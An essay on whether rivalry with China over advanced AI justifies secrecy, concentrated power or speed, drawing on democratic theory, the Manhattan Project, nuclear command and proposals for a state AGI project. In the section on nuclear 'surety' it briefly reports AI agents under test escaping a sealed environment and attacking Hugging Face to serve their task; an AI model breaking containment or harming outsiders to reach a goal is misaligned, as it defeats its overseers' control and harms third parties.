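# What Liberal Democratic Values Require of a State Competing with Rivals over Advanced AI

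## Liberal democracy and the argument from competition

In a liberal democracy, citizens choose who governs, public law authorises what the government does, and a constitution protects individuals from both officials and majorities. Several liberal democracies, chiefly the United States, are competing with China over advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that governments and companies are trying to build. The argument from competition is that a rival's progress justifies measures a democracy would otherwise refuse, such as hiding what a system can do, putting its development under a single command, or skipping the tests and debates that would delay it. Some officials, executives and analysts make this argument about AI. Defenders of wartime nuclear secrecy reasoned the same way, and political theorists have argued since the seventeenth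 century over how far danger from abroad frees a government from its own law.

### The competition in late 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones in AI by a margin that evaluators put in months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that Chinese models have trailed consistently over the past year, most clearly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability. Qian studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI and considers many claims of a Chinese advantage ill-informed. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the China scholar Samm Sacks calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings in July 2026. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, as Anthropic, OpenAI,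 Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models. A developer a few months behind will rank close to the leaders just after its own release and well below them a little later, so a lead can be both consistent and narrow.

President Trump said that September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), policy debate in Washington is sometimes framed as a "race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), while Beijing talks more about economic and industrial uses. By 2030, China aims to lead the world in AI, build an AI industry worth $100 billion, and add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Its leaders also want military uses, but they have fears about the technology. Chen Yixin, who heads the state security ministry, warned in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political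 and ideological security.

Several analysts conclude that the United States and China are running different races. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing does not expect the most powerful model to decide the contest, and so favours cheap, easily exported, open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre counted five US-China races in a 2025 article, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) note in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies promoted the idea of a single race.

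China's emphasis on cheap, widely used systems may be less of a choice than Osaji suggests. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to both Beijing's policy focus and the constraints on Chinese industry. US-led export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can get. To the extent that this shortage explains their priorities, they would presumably turn back towards the frontier if it eased. The dispute matters for policy because a government that fears falling behind in raw capability has a reason to hurry its training runs, while one mainly worried that the rest of the world will build on Chinese models would do better to spread its own. Secrecy and tight control would make that harder.

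### Four democratic ideas

Accountability is the duty of those who hold power to explain their acts to someone who can judge and sanction them. A mayor who overspends on a bridge answers to auditors and then to voters, and can lose office. Accountability requires the explanation, the ability to judge it and the power to sanction. Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* recalls how US Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defended warrantless surveillance by saying that it had been extremely helpful against terrorist attacks but that the programme was too highly classified for him to give examples, which left citizens with an explanation they had no means of judging.

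Publicity is the principle that the reasons for a policy must be open to the people it binds, or at least that the reasons for any secrecy must be. Immanuel Kant gave the classic version in 1795, which holds that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) illustrates the test with a police operation against a local mafia. If the police announced the date, every suspect would hide, but they can publish the general rule that they may mount surprise raids without defeating the raids. The test's weakness is that the result depends on how generally one states the rule, and Kant did not say how general it should be. An official who describes a secret programme vaguely enough ("measures necessary for national security") can make almost anything pass the test.

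Constitutional limits restrict what a government may legally do, even with majority support. Courts, legislatures and the division of powers enforce them. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban under the Constitution.

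Under the separation of powers, different bodies make the law, carry it out and judge disputes about it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. His lawyers argued that the war made the seizure necessary, but the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had passed no law allowing it.

### Three forms of the argument

The argument from competition can support secrecy, concentrated power or speed. All three versions rest on the premise that the rival poses a danger. Each also needs the premises that the proposed measure would help against the rival and that ordinary democratic safeguards would undermine the measure.

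| | For secrecy | For concentrated power | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A rival that takes the lead in advanced AI could dominate the country. | A rival that takes the lead in advanced AI could dominate the country. | A rival that takes the lead in advanced AI could dominate the country. |
| Means | Withholding information about AI systems keeps the rival from catching up. | One command over talent, money and compute (chips and computing capacity) achieves more than many separate companies and agencies. | Building and deploying sooner keeps the rival from taking the lead. |
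| Conflict | Informing citizens, legislators or judges would inform the rival as well. | Outside checks on that command would throw its advantage away. | Safety tests, legislation and court review take longer than the lead allows. |
| Conclusion | The state may withhold what it would ordinarily have to disclose. | The state may gather the power and loosen the checks on it. | The state may skip or postpone those steps. |

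The danger premise is most convincing to people who expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to give its first owner a decisive advantage. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI would let one state overpower a rival with nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike would have to succeed without realistic rehearsal, against a defender that can use decoys, randomise its movements and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon worries more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction and about mass subversion. If he is right, conquest is an unlikely outcome for the United States or China, though his argument is less reassuring for a democracy without a nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so an unfounded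 fear can still start a war.

Whether secrecy helps depends on how knowledge reaches the rival. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model to imitate a stronger one. Beijing rejects the accusation, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes it in The Korea Times as still contested. If it is correct, the knowledge leaked through access to the models, and withholding test results from a legislature would not have stopped it. The theft of designs or of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) is a better reason for secrecy. Even then, the conflict premise needs separate support, because a judge or a committee can read a document in a closed room without the rival reading it.

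The evidence on concentrated power is indirect, because it concerns whole economies, and a single AI project inside a democracy might do better or worse. Shen and Kessler (2024), in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, grant that China's top-down system has advantages in speed and long-term planning. But they also point to the regulatory crackdown that began in 2020 and wiped $1.1 trillion off China's technology industry, and they count predictable law among the American assets. RAND likewise credits Chinese state support with strengthening an already competitive private sector, but criticises the state for allocating scarce AI chips inefficiently.

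The argument for speed lacks a clear standard for how large a lead is enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the matter, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer; their policies implied that a larger one was always better. If no lead is ever enough, evidence about its size cannot count for or against the conflict premise. Qian also finds that people understate the lead by citing Chinese strengths that have little bearing on it. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack advanced chips and memory, which extra power cannot replace.

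Experts also disagree about whether speed makes anyone safer. Sarah Kreps, in a collection published with colleagues, sees the main risk of miscalculation in a long period when states are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage holds that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as systems become more capable. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, so governments cannot readily combine it with the argument for secrecy.

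### When a democracy may keep secrets

Dennis Thompson's essay *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) is the usual starting point for the view that a democracy can keep secrets on democratic terms. Thompson saw the conflict as internal to democracy, because citizens need information to hold officials to account, yet some policies they would want cannot work in the open. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two conditions in the essay. The secrecy must be necessary, and it must satisfy what Thompson called "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The first order is the content of the secret, such as the location of an arms depot. The second order is the decision to keep such locations secret, which a government must be able to defend in public. Mokrosinska suggests that this view rests on hypothetical consent, meaning that citizens might well accept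 the secret policies if someone could ask them.

Thompson and Amy Gutmann turned this into a working rule. A government may keep the details of a policy secret, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards. Sagar applies the rule to secret prisons. A government could run them only if citizens had first approved the general policy, but it would not need to discuss any particular prison.

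Sagar objects that somebody must judge how much harm a disclosure would do, and that this is nearly always the executive, the body that citizens want to check. Because giving reasons for a secret can itself reveal something, the executive also decides how much of a reason to give. Former CIA director William Colby told Congress that publishing even one total for the intelligence budget would start a debate that ended in a description of the agencies' activities, and in 2005 a federal judge held that the decision belonged by statute to the Director of Central Intelligence. But in 2007 Congress passed a law requiring the government to publish the yearly total. The details have stayed classified, contrary to Colby's prediction, and Congress was able to overrule the executive about its own secret once it had the will to act.

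Thompson's principle also distinguishes secret facts from secret rules. *Secret Law* (2018) treats secret rules as a grave threat to accountability, liberty and the separation of powers, while accepting that they serve practical security purposes and are sometimes nearly harmless. A soldier's orders can be kept secret with little loss to self-government, but citizens who cannot read the law that empowers the army cannot tell whether the army is acting lawfully.

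### Powers that expire

Constitutional emergency powers offer a second way to respond to danger within the law. *The Law of the Exception* (2004), by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, takes the Roman dictatorship as its model. The Senate called for a dictator, a consul named one, and the dictator held office for at most six months to end the danger and restore the ordinary constitution. The safeguards are that those who declare the emergency do not get the powers and that the powers lapse. Friedrich Hayek proposed a stricter version in a passage that the Mises Institute reproduces. An assembly that declared an emergency would give up its own normal powers and keep only the right to revoke those it had conferred on another body. American practice is looser, since the president both declares a national emergency and uses the powers that follow. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over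 Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later.

Katz and McCubbins argue in *Constitutions of Exception* that clauses allowing the suspension of a constitution threaten democratic stability. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska raises a more general difficulty, borrowing from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. Even if a law listed every emergency that would justify suspending it, a government facing a crisis missing from the list would say that this crisis justified suspending the list. Mokrosinska sees the same problem in the British government's veto on releasing the Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq. The statute reserved the veto for exceptional circumstances, but the Information Commissioner observed that requests for important Cabinet minutes would, by definition, always count as exceptional.

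Competition over AI fits the Roman model poorly. A dictator's task ended when the invader withdrew, but nobody has defined what would end the contest with China. As long as each new model from a rival can justify extending a power granted "for the duration", that power could last indefinitely.

### The case for executive discretion

John Locke thought that no set of laws could foresee everything. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he defended prerogative, the power of the executive to act for the public good where the law is silent and sometimes against its letter. In his example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke gave the executive even more latitude in foreign affairs, because standing laws cannot fix in advance the right course in war and alliances, which depends on what foreigners do. But he held that prerogative exists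 only for the people's good, and that the people may resist a ruler who turns it against them.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave the modern argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They claim that a reasonably competent government has already taken the measures that improve security without reducing liberty, so any further gain in security must reduce liberty. When a threat grows, the best balance moves towards security. Finding that balance then takes speed, secrecy and specialised information, which the executive has and judges and legislators mostly lack. Posner and Vermeule concede that governments will make mistakes, but they see no reason to expect fewer from judges who review government decisions in an emergency. They conclude that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive. They also doubt that emergency powers accumulate from one crisis to the next. In *The Executive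 Unbound* (2010), they added that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president more than law does.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with secrecy, because public opinion can restrain only what the public knows about. Sagar cites a study of half a century of American polling in which Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro concluded that central control of information had let administrations lead opinion on foreign affairs. *The Bound Executive* (2021) tested the claim about checks in a crisis by comparing the theory of an executive free of legal constraint with how countries governed during the 2020 pandemic and, as its title indicates, rejected the theory. But a pandemic is an easier case for checks on the executive than advanced AI, because anyone could count hospital admissions, whereas very few people outside a laboratory or an intelligence service can say what an unreleased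 AI system does. Posner and Vermeule's point about information is strongest for such systems, and one reasonable response is to give some outsiders the information.

On a position closer to Locke's, the law stays intact and officials may break it at their own risk. In the Blog of the APA essay, Mokrosinska uses David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. Justifying an act means giving reasons that were available beforehand, while an act is vindicated when a community later finds that it has no cause to regret it, even though it was wrong. Necessity can vindicate a secret programme without authorising it. This position avoids stretching the law to cover every crisis, but it works only if the community eventually learns what happened.

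### The duty to protect, and four questions

A liberal state also owes its citizens protection from foreign domination, from living at the mercy of a power they cannot vote out. This duty is as much a part of liberalism as accountability is. A democracy that kept all its procedures but had to take orders from a foreign government would have lost what the procedures were for. This is the truth in Gabriel Schoenfeld's remark that self-preservation is "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". The duty also limits how the state may protect its citizens. An unchecked government at home would dominate them too, and the duty does not support measures that do nothing to hold off the rival.

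Any measure that a government defends by pointing to a rival raises several questions. The first is whether public law authorises it. Thompson's principle requires at least this much, since citizens can accept a secret in advance only if they can read the rule that permits it. The second is whether anyone outside the executive can check it. Given Sagar's objection, this depends on access as well as legal powers, because a court or committee can do little if it sees only what the executive chooses to show it. The third is whether the competition really requires the measure. Answering this means examining the premises about means and conflict one at a time, and asking in particular whether a less drastic step would be enough.

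The last question is whether a later government or legislature can undo the measure. Ferejohn and Pasquino's answer was an expiry date, which works when the measure confers a legal power. But a statute on AI may also move chips, staff and the most capable models into a few hands, and its expiry would not move them back.

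## The atomic bomb: how one democracy ran a secret weapons race

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, run with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt backed it because his scientific advisers feared that Nazi Germany would get a bomb first. He kept the project, which cost about $2 billion, secret from nearly all of Congress, the public and his vice president. Advocates of a similar project for AI now cite its success, while critics point out that the Germans had given up on a bomb before the Americans had properly started.

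### Paying for the bomb

The US government can spend only what Congress appropriates, so the War Department could not keep the project entirely to itself. At first it used money that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers, but by early 1944 it needed far more. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, briefed the leaders of the House in February and those of the Senate in June. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they asked the leaders to hide the money in a military spending bill and discourage questions about it. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates and found no discussion of the item. She estimates that seven or eight legislators knew its purpose. One senator was invited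 to the briefing by telephone an hour before it began and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going.

More members of Congress knew that something very large was going on. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson (1945), told him that he and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee, off the record. In February 1945 Patterson told another subcommittee that the War Department had spent $1.2 billion on the project, then declined to answer several questions. The project employed 120,000 people by then, and members had heard rumours of waste from their constituents. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who liked to inspect military sites in person, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson proposed to show him what the Army had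 spent on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Roosevelt's death.

Congress therefore kept its vote on the money but lost most of its ability to judge how the executive used it. One can defend this because the leaders who agreed to the arrangement were elected politicians of both parties, and an open debate would have revealed to Germany that the United States thought a bomb feasible. But Thompson's principle of publicity about the secrecy itself would have required Congress to debate openly whether wartime appropriations could carry false labels, and Congress never did. The leaders also depended entirely on Stimson and Bush for their knowledge of the German threat.

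Aftergood (2014) traces several practices of postwar secret programmes to the Manhattan Project, including hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress. He also notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations.

### What Truman knew

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in the defence programme. In June 1943 it began asking about land the Army was buying near Pasco, Washington, for a plutonium plant. Stimson asked him to leave the site alone and, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. The same account slightly overstates Truman's ignorance when it says he did not know that the project existed until he became president on 12 April 1945. In July 1943 he wrote to a former Senate colleague, Lewis Schwellenbach, that the land was for a plant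 to make a secret explosive weapon. His committee later decided to visit Pasco anyway, and the War Department refused. Truman had no official briefing even as vice president, and he seems to have known little beyond the rumour he had passed on to Schwellenbach.

Truman's first full briefing came on 25 April, less than four months before Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, brought a 23-page report, and Stimson brought a shorter paper on what the bomb might do to civilisation. The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most, and Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much in that time. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. In July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely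 believed this. He also argues that Truman may not have realised that the Army would drop two bombs within days of each other. If so, the only elected official with authority over the bomb misunderstood how his government was about to use it.

Joseph Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies when Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. The secrecy was meant to keep the project from Germany, and it may well have succeeded. It kept the United States Senate largely uninformed, but it failed against the Soviet Union, which was then an ally and became the next rival.

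### A race with one runner

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But as *Are you really in a race?* recounts, the Germans decided in 1942 against a project on the American scale. American fears peaked at about the same time. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned Bush that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had acted on it.

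By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but that he could not disregard it while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained. A month later, Stimson told the House leaders that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he described the race as something from the early part of the effort. The executive therefore made its strongest claim to Congress about the German threat just when it needed the money, and after its closest ally had largely stopped believing it. Stimson may have been sincere, but the legislators had no way to find out that the British disagreed.

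In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg that gave firm evidence that Germany had no bomb and was far behind in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called the evidence irrefutable, but at the time he and Groves wanted confirmation, which they got the following spring. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, and its target was now Japan, which had no serious bomb programme.

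Groves was asking for proof that something did not exist. A very high standard of proof is defensible when the feared outcome is a nuclear-armed Hitler. But a government that demands certainty about a rival's weakness will almost never have a reason to stop, and an official who wants his project to continue has a strong incentive to demand that certainty. Qian found much the same problem in Washington's thinking about the lead in AI. In 1944, someone outside the project should have read the British assessment and asked whether it changed anything.

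Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. He was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he also reports why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues hoped it would save American lives by shortening the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

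Security officers confronted Rotblat's superior with a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying, then conceded that it was worthless. They still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat gave this account forty years later, but if it is right about the ban, his departure could not have prompted his colleagues to reconsider.

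### Dissent through official channels

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence the decision from inside. In June 1945, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck sent a report to the War Department. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that secrecy would preserve an American monopoly for a few years at most, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to prevent one. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many nations. The scientists claimed no special authority on policy, but said they were among the few citizens who knew of a danger that the rest of the country could not discuss. They doubted that Americans, if properly informed, would want their country to be the first to use such a weapon against civilians.

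A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered the proposed demonstration and reported on 16 June that they could think of none likely to end the war. The panel advised the Interim Committee, a small group under Stimson that had already recommended using the bomb without warning.

Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck report, then wrote directly to the president. He had drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that first warned Roosevelt about a German bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They began by noting that the American people did not know about the discoveries behind the bomb. Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that the FBI was following Szilard at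 the time and that Groves was asking Winston Churchill's science adviser how to counter him. Szilard sent the petition up through the Army, which delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and Truman never saw it.

Truman might well have rejected the petition if he had seen it. Stimson and the military expected a great many Americans to die in an invasion of Japan, and the petitioners could only answer that they hoped Japan would accept stated terms. But Groves, who wanted to use the bomb, controlled the channel through which its critics had to write to the president, and they could not appeal to Congress or the newspapers without committing a crime.

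### Putting the bomb under law

After Hiroshima the government no longer had to hide the bomb's existence, and Congress could argue about who should control it. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had already prepared. It would have created a part-time commission, on which serving officers could sit, and a powerful administrator. It would also have imposed long prison sentences for breaches of security. Oppenheimer and several other senior scientists supported it, largely because they wanted a law quickly. May's committee at first allowed one day of hearings.

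The May-Johnson bill appalled many younger scientists. During the war they had worked under Groves's system of compartmentalisation, in which people knew only what their own task required, and they feared the bill would make it permanent. They lobbied against it in Washington, and by the end of the year it had stalled. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new special committee, held long public hearings and introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission. Truman (1946), in *Letter to Senator McMahon*, praised the hearings as "in keeping with democratic tradition" and asked for an all-civilian commission. Then in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The Senate added a military liaison committee to McMahon's bill and tightened its secrecy rules, changing the heading of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

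Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It transferred the weapons, laboratories and factories from the Army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also set up a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives, and obliged the commission to keep them "fully and currently informed". Congress now had a body with a legal right to the secrets and time to study them, which it had lacked in 1944. The Army completed the transfer by January 1947, so Congress had undone a wartime concentration of power within about a year and a half of the war's end. The United States kept the weapons, and the Soviet test of 1949 removed most of the remaining interest in giving them up.

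The act also created a category of secret called "restricted data", which covered all information on making atomic weapons, producing their materials or generating nuclear power, until the commission decided to release it. Such information was secret as soon as it existed, without an official having to decide to classify it, and the government has maintained that the rule covers even ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer had put together from interviews and unclassified material. It dropped the case months later, after other publications had printed similar information. The Pentagon Papers had concerned embarrassing history, whereas this article arguably contained a weapon design, and the judge thought that wrongly allowing publication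 could lead to nuclear war. Even so, Thompson requires the justification to come before the secrecy, and a rule that makes secrecy the default reverses that order.

One weakness of the Joint Committee was that its members came to care about atomic weapons as much as the people they oversaw did, and often more. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers secretly recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon, by then the Joint Committee's chairman, pressed Truman hard to go ahead, and Truman approved it in January 1950. Access to secret information had equipped the legislators to judge the issue, but the public had heard almost none of the argument and had little basis for evaluating what the legislators did.

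### What the secrecy hid

The civilian commission used secrecy to protect itself as well as the country. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it, mostly without the patients' knowledge. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an officer at the commission, told staff to classify documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A New Mexico newspaper identified several patients in 1993, and President Clinton appointed an advisory committee. It reported in 1995 that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Many were harmless tracer studies, in which patients took tiny doses, but the committee found that officials had kept some records secret to avoid embarrassment and liability.

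Secrecy distorted the public's view of the rival in the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials and journalists warned that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 500 Soviet missiles by 1960. The National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 forecast 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. The June 1961 estimate put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. That September, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut the estimate to 10 to 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, and the United States had about forty.

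John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because American spy planes had found little sign of it. But their photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union, and publishing them would have revealed what the planes could do. This was a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it meant that voters chose a president based on a false belief about Soviet strength. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, also contributed to this belief by consistently giving higher estimates than the Army and Navy, as did the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev by boasting about missiles he did not have. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was well ahead, which it could do without publishing the photographs.

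The two episodes support the claim that American leaders greatly overestimated a rival's progress twice in twenty years, and that secrecy kept the evidence of their error from most of those who could have challenged it. They do not prove that arms races are illusions, although they are sometimes cited as proof. *Are you really in a race?* argues that both the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up mainly accelerated dangerous developments by one side. That argument underrates the uncertainty at the time, and the Soviet Union did build a huge missile force later in the 1960s.

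### Guardians and monarchs

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. The order of July 1945 had allowed the Army's airmen to drop further bombs as they became available. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall in a memo that another would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon, according to a cabinet member's diary, Truman said he had stopped the atomic bombing because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. The act of 1946 left the weapons with civilians until the president ordered a transfer. During the 1950s most of the weapons passed to the armed forces, and missiles cut the warning of an attack to half an hour or less. The president kept the power to order their use, and needs no one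 else's agreement.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy Versus Guardianship* (1985), Robert Dahl, a leading democratic theorist, argued that Americans had in practice handed nuclear policy to guardians, his term (after Plato) for rulers who govern because they supposedly know best. He held that the hardest decisions about nuclear weapons are moral, such as how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill for its own safety, and that physicists and generals have no special competence to make them. He granted that nuclear strategy is technical and that most citizens know very little about it, but he argued that even the experts' technical knowledge is thin, since nobody has fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Citizens can delegate a decision on terms that let them take it back, but Dahl believed that Americans had given up control over nuclear weapons altogether.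 One of the remedies he proposed was an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, who would study an issue at length with expert help.

Elaine Scarry went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy: Choosing Between Democracy and Doom* (2014). She argues that a weapon that lets one person kill millions is incompatible with constitutional government, however wisely that person behaves. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading military power across the population. A conventional war needs legislators to vote for it and many soldiers to fight it, and either group can refuse, but a nuclear launch requires neither. Scarry concludes that the country must eliminate the weapons, because no procedure for using them can restore the consent of legislators and soldiers. Her reading of the Second Amendment is unusual,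 but her main point doesn't depend on it. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and a president could start and finish a nuclear war before Congress met.

Defenders of the present system reply that deterrence requires secrecy and one person who can decide quickly. An enemy who knew where American submarines were could destroy them, and one who expected a long debate might gamble on striking first. The president is at least elected, and citizens know in advance that the office carries this power. Much of this is right, and the secrecy is compatible with Thompson's principle because the policy of hiding submarines is public. The case for speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way, though even then submarines that survive an attack can retaliate hours later. It hardly applies to a decision to use nuclear weapons first. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes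 that bills in Congress would limit the president's authority over first use, and that some other nuclear-armed states already require more than one person to make the decision.

### How far the analogy extends to AI

Rebecca Gibbons, who writes on nuclear policy, finds the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI most useful for drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic decide when to release models that other people could use to cause great harm. The harm would come later and less directly than from a nuclear launch, but Gibbons sees a similar case for involving more than one person in the decision.

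The guardrails on nuclear weapons differ from those on AI. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can remove an unfit one under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, and officers may refuse an unlawful order. Gibbons observes that AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. She perhaps makes the nuclear guardrails sound stronger than they are, though she concedes there are questions about how they work. Impeachment takes at least weeks and a launch takes minutes, so of the four only an officer's refusal could stop an order already given. Still, the rule about who may launch is public, and people can campaign to change it.

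The analogy also fails on what the Pentagon calls surety, the practice of keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Nuclear states lock their weapons away, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. Gibbons adds that even a model still being tested may be hard to contain. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sealed environment found a way onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, and that it is unclear whether anyone can provide it.

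AI also differs from the bomb in who understands the technology. The government started the bomb project, paid for it and understood the science, which is why Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites". In 1944 legislators had to get information out of the War Department. Today private companies build the leading models, and the executive itself may depend on them to learn what the models can do. To inform Congress about such models, a joint committee on the 1946 pattern would need a right to information from the companies as well as to whatever the executive knew.

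## Proposals for a single government-run AGI project

Since 2024 several writers and one official commission have proposed that the US government take charge of building AGI, much as it did with the atomic bomb. The government would bring the leading companies' researchers and compute together in one project, guard it as it guards nuclear weapons, and try to finish before China does. This is the strongest form of the argument that competition justifies concentrating power. Supporters also defend the project as the democratic option, because elected leaders would control a technology that a few chief executives control now.

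### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in 2024, in *The Project*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He presented it mainly as a forecast, expecting some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that as models improved, officials would see AI as a decisive military technology and would not leave superintelligence to start-ups. He thought nationalisation was possible but unlikely. The government would probably work with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture they would join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

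Aschenbrenner's most concrete reason for a government-run project is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he doubts that a private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing the weights once they became its top priority. He thinks only the state can supply the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection of data centres. If the weights leak, the lead over China disappears, along with any time the developers had hoped to spend on safety.

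One argument for a single project is that pooling scientists and chips would lengthen the American lead, and the project could then use up part of that lead by slowing down when a system looked dangerous. Separate companies would struggle to slow down, since each would fear that the others would carry on. Aschenbrenner considers ordinary regulation too slow when the situation might change every week. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights.

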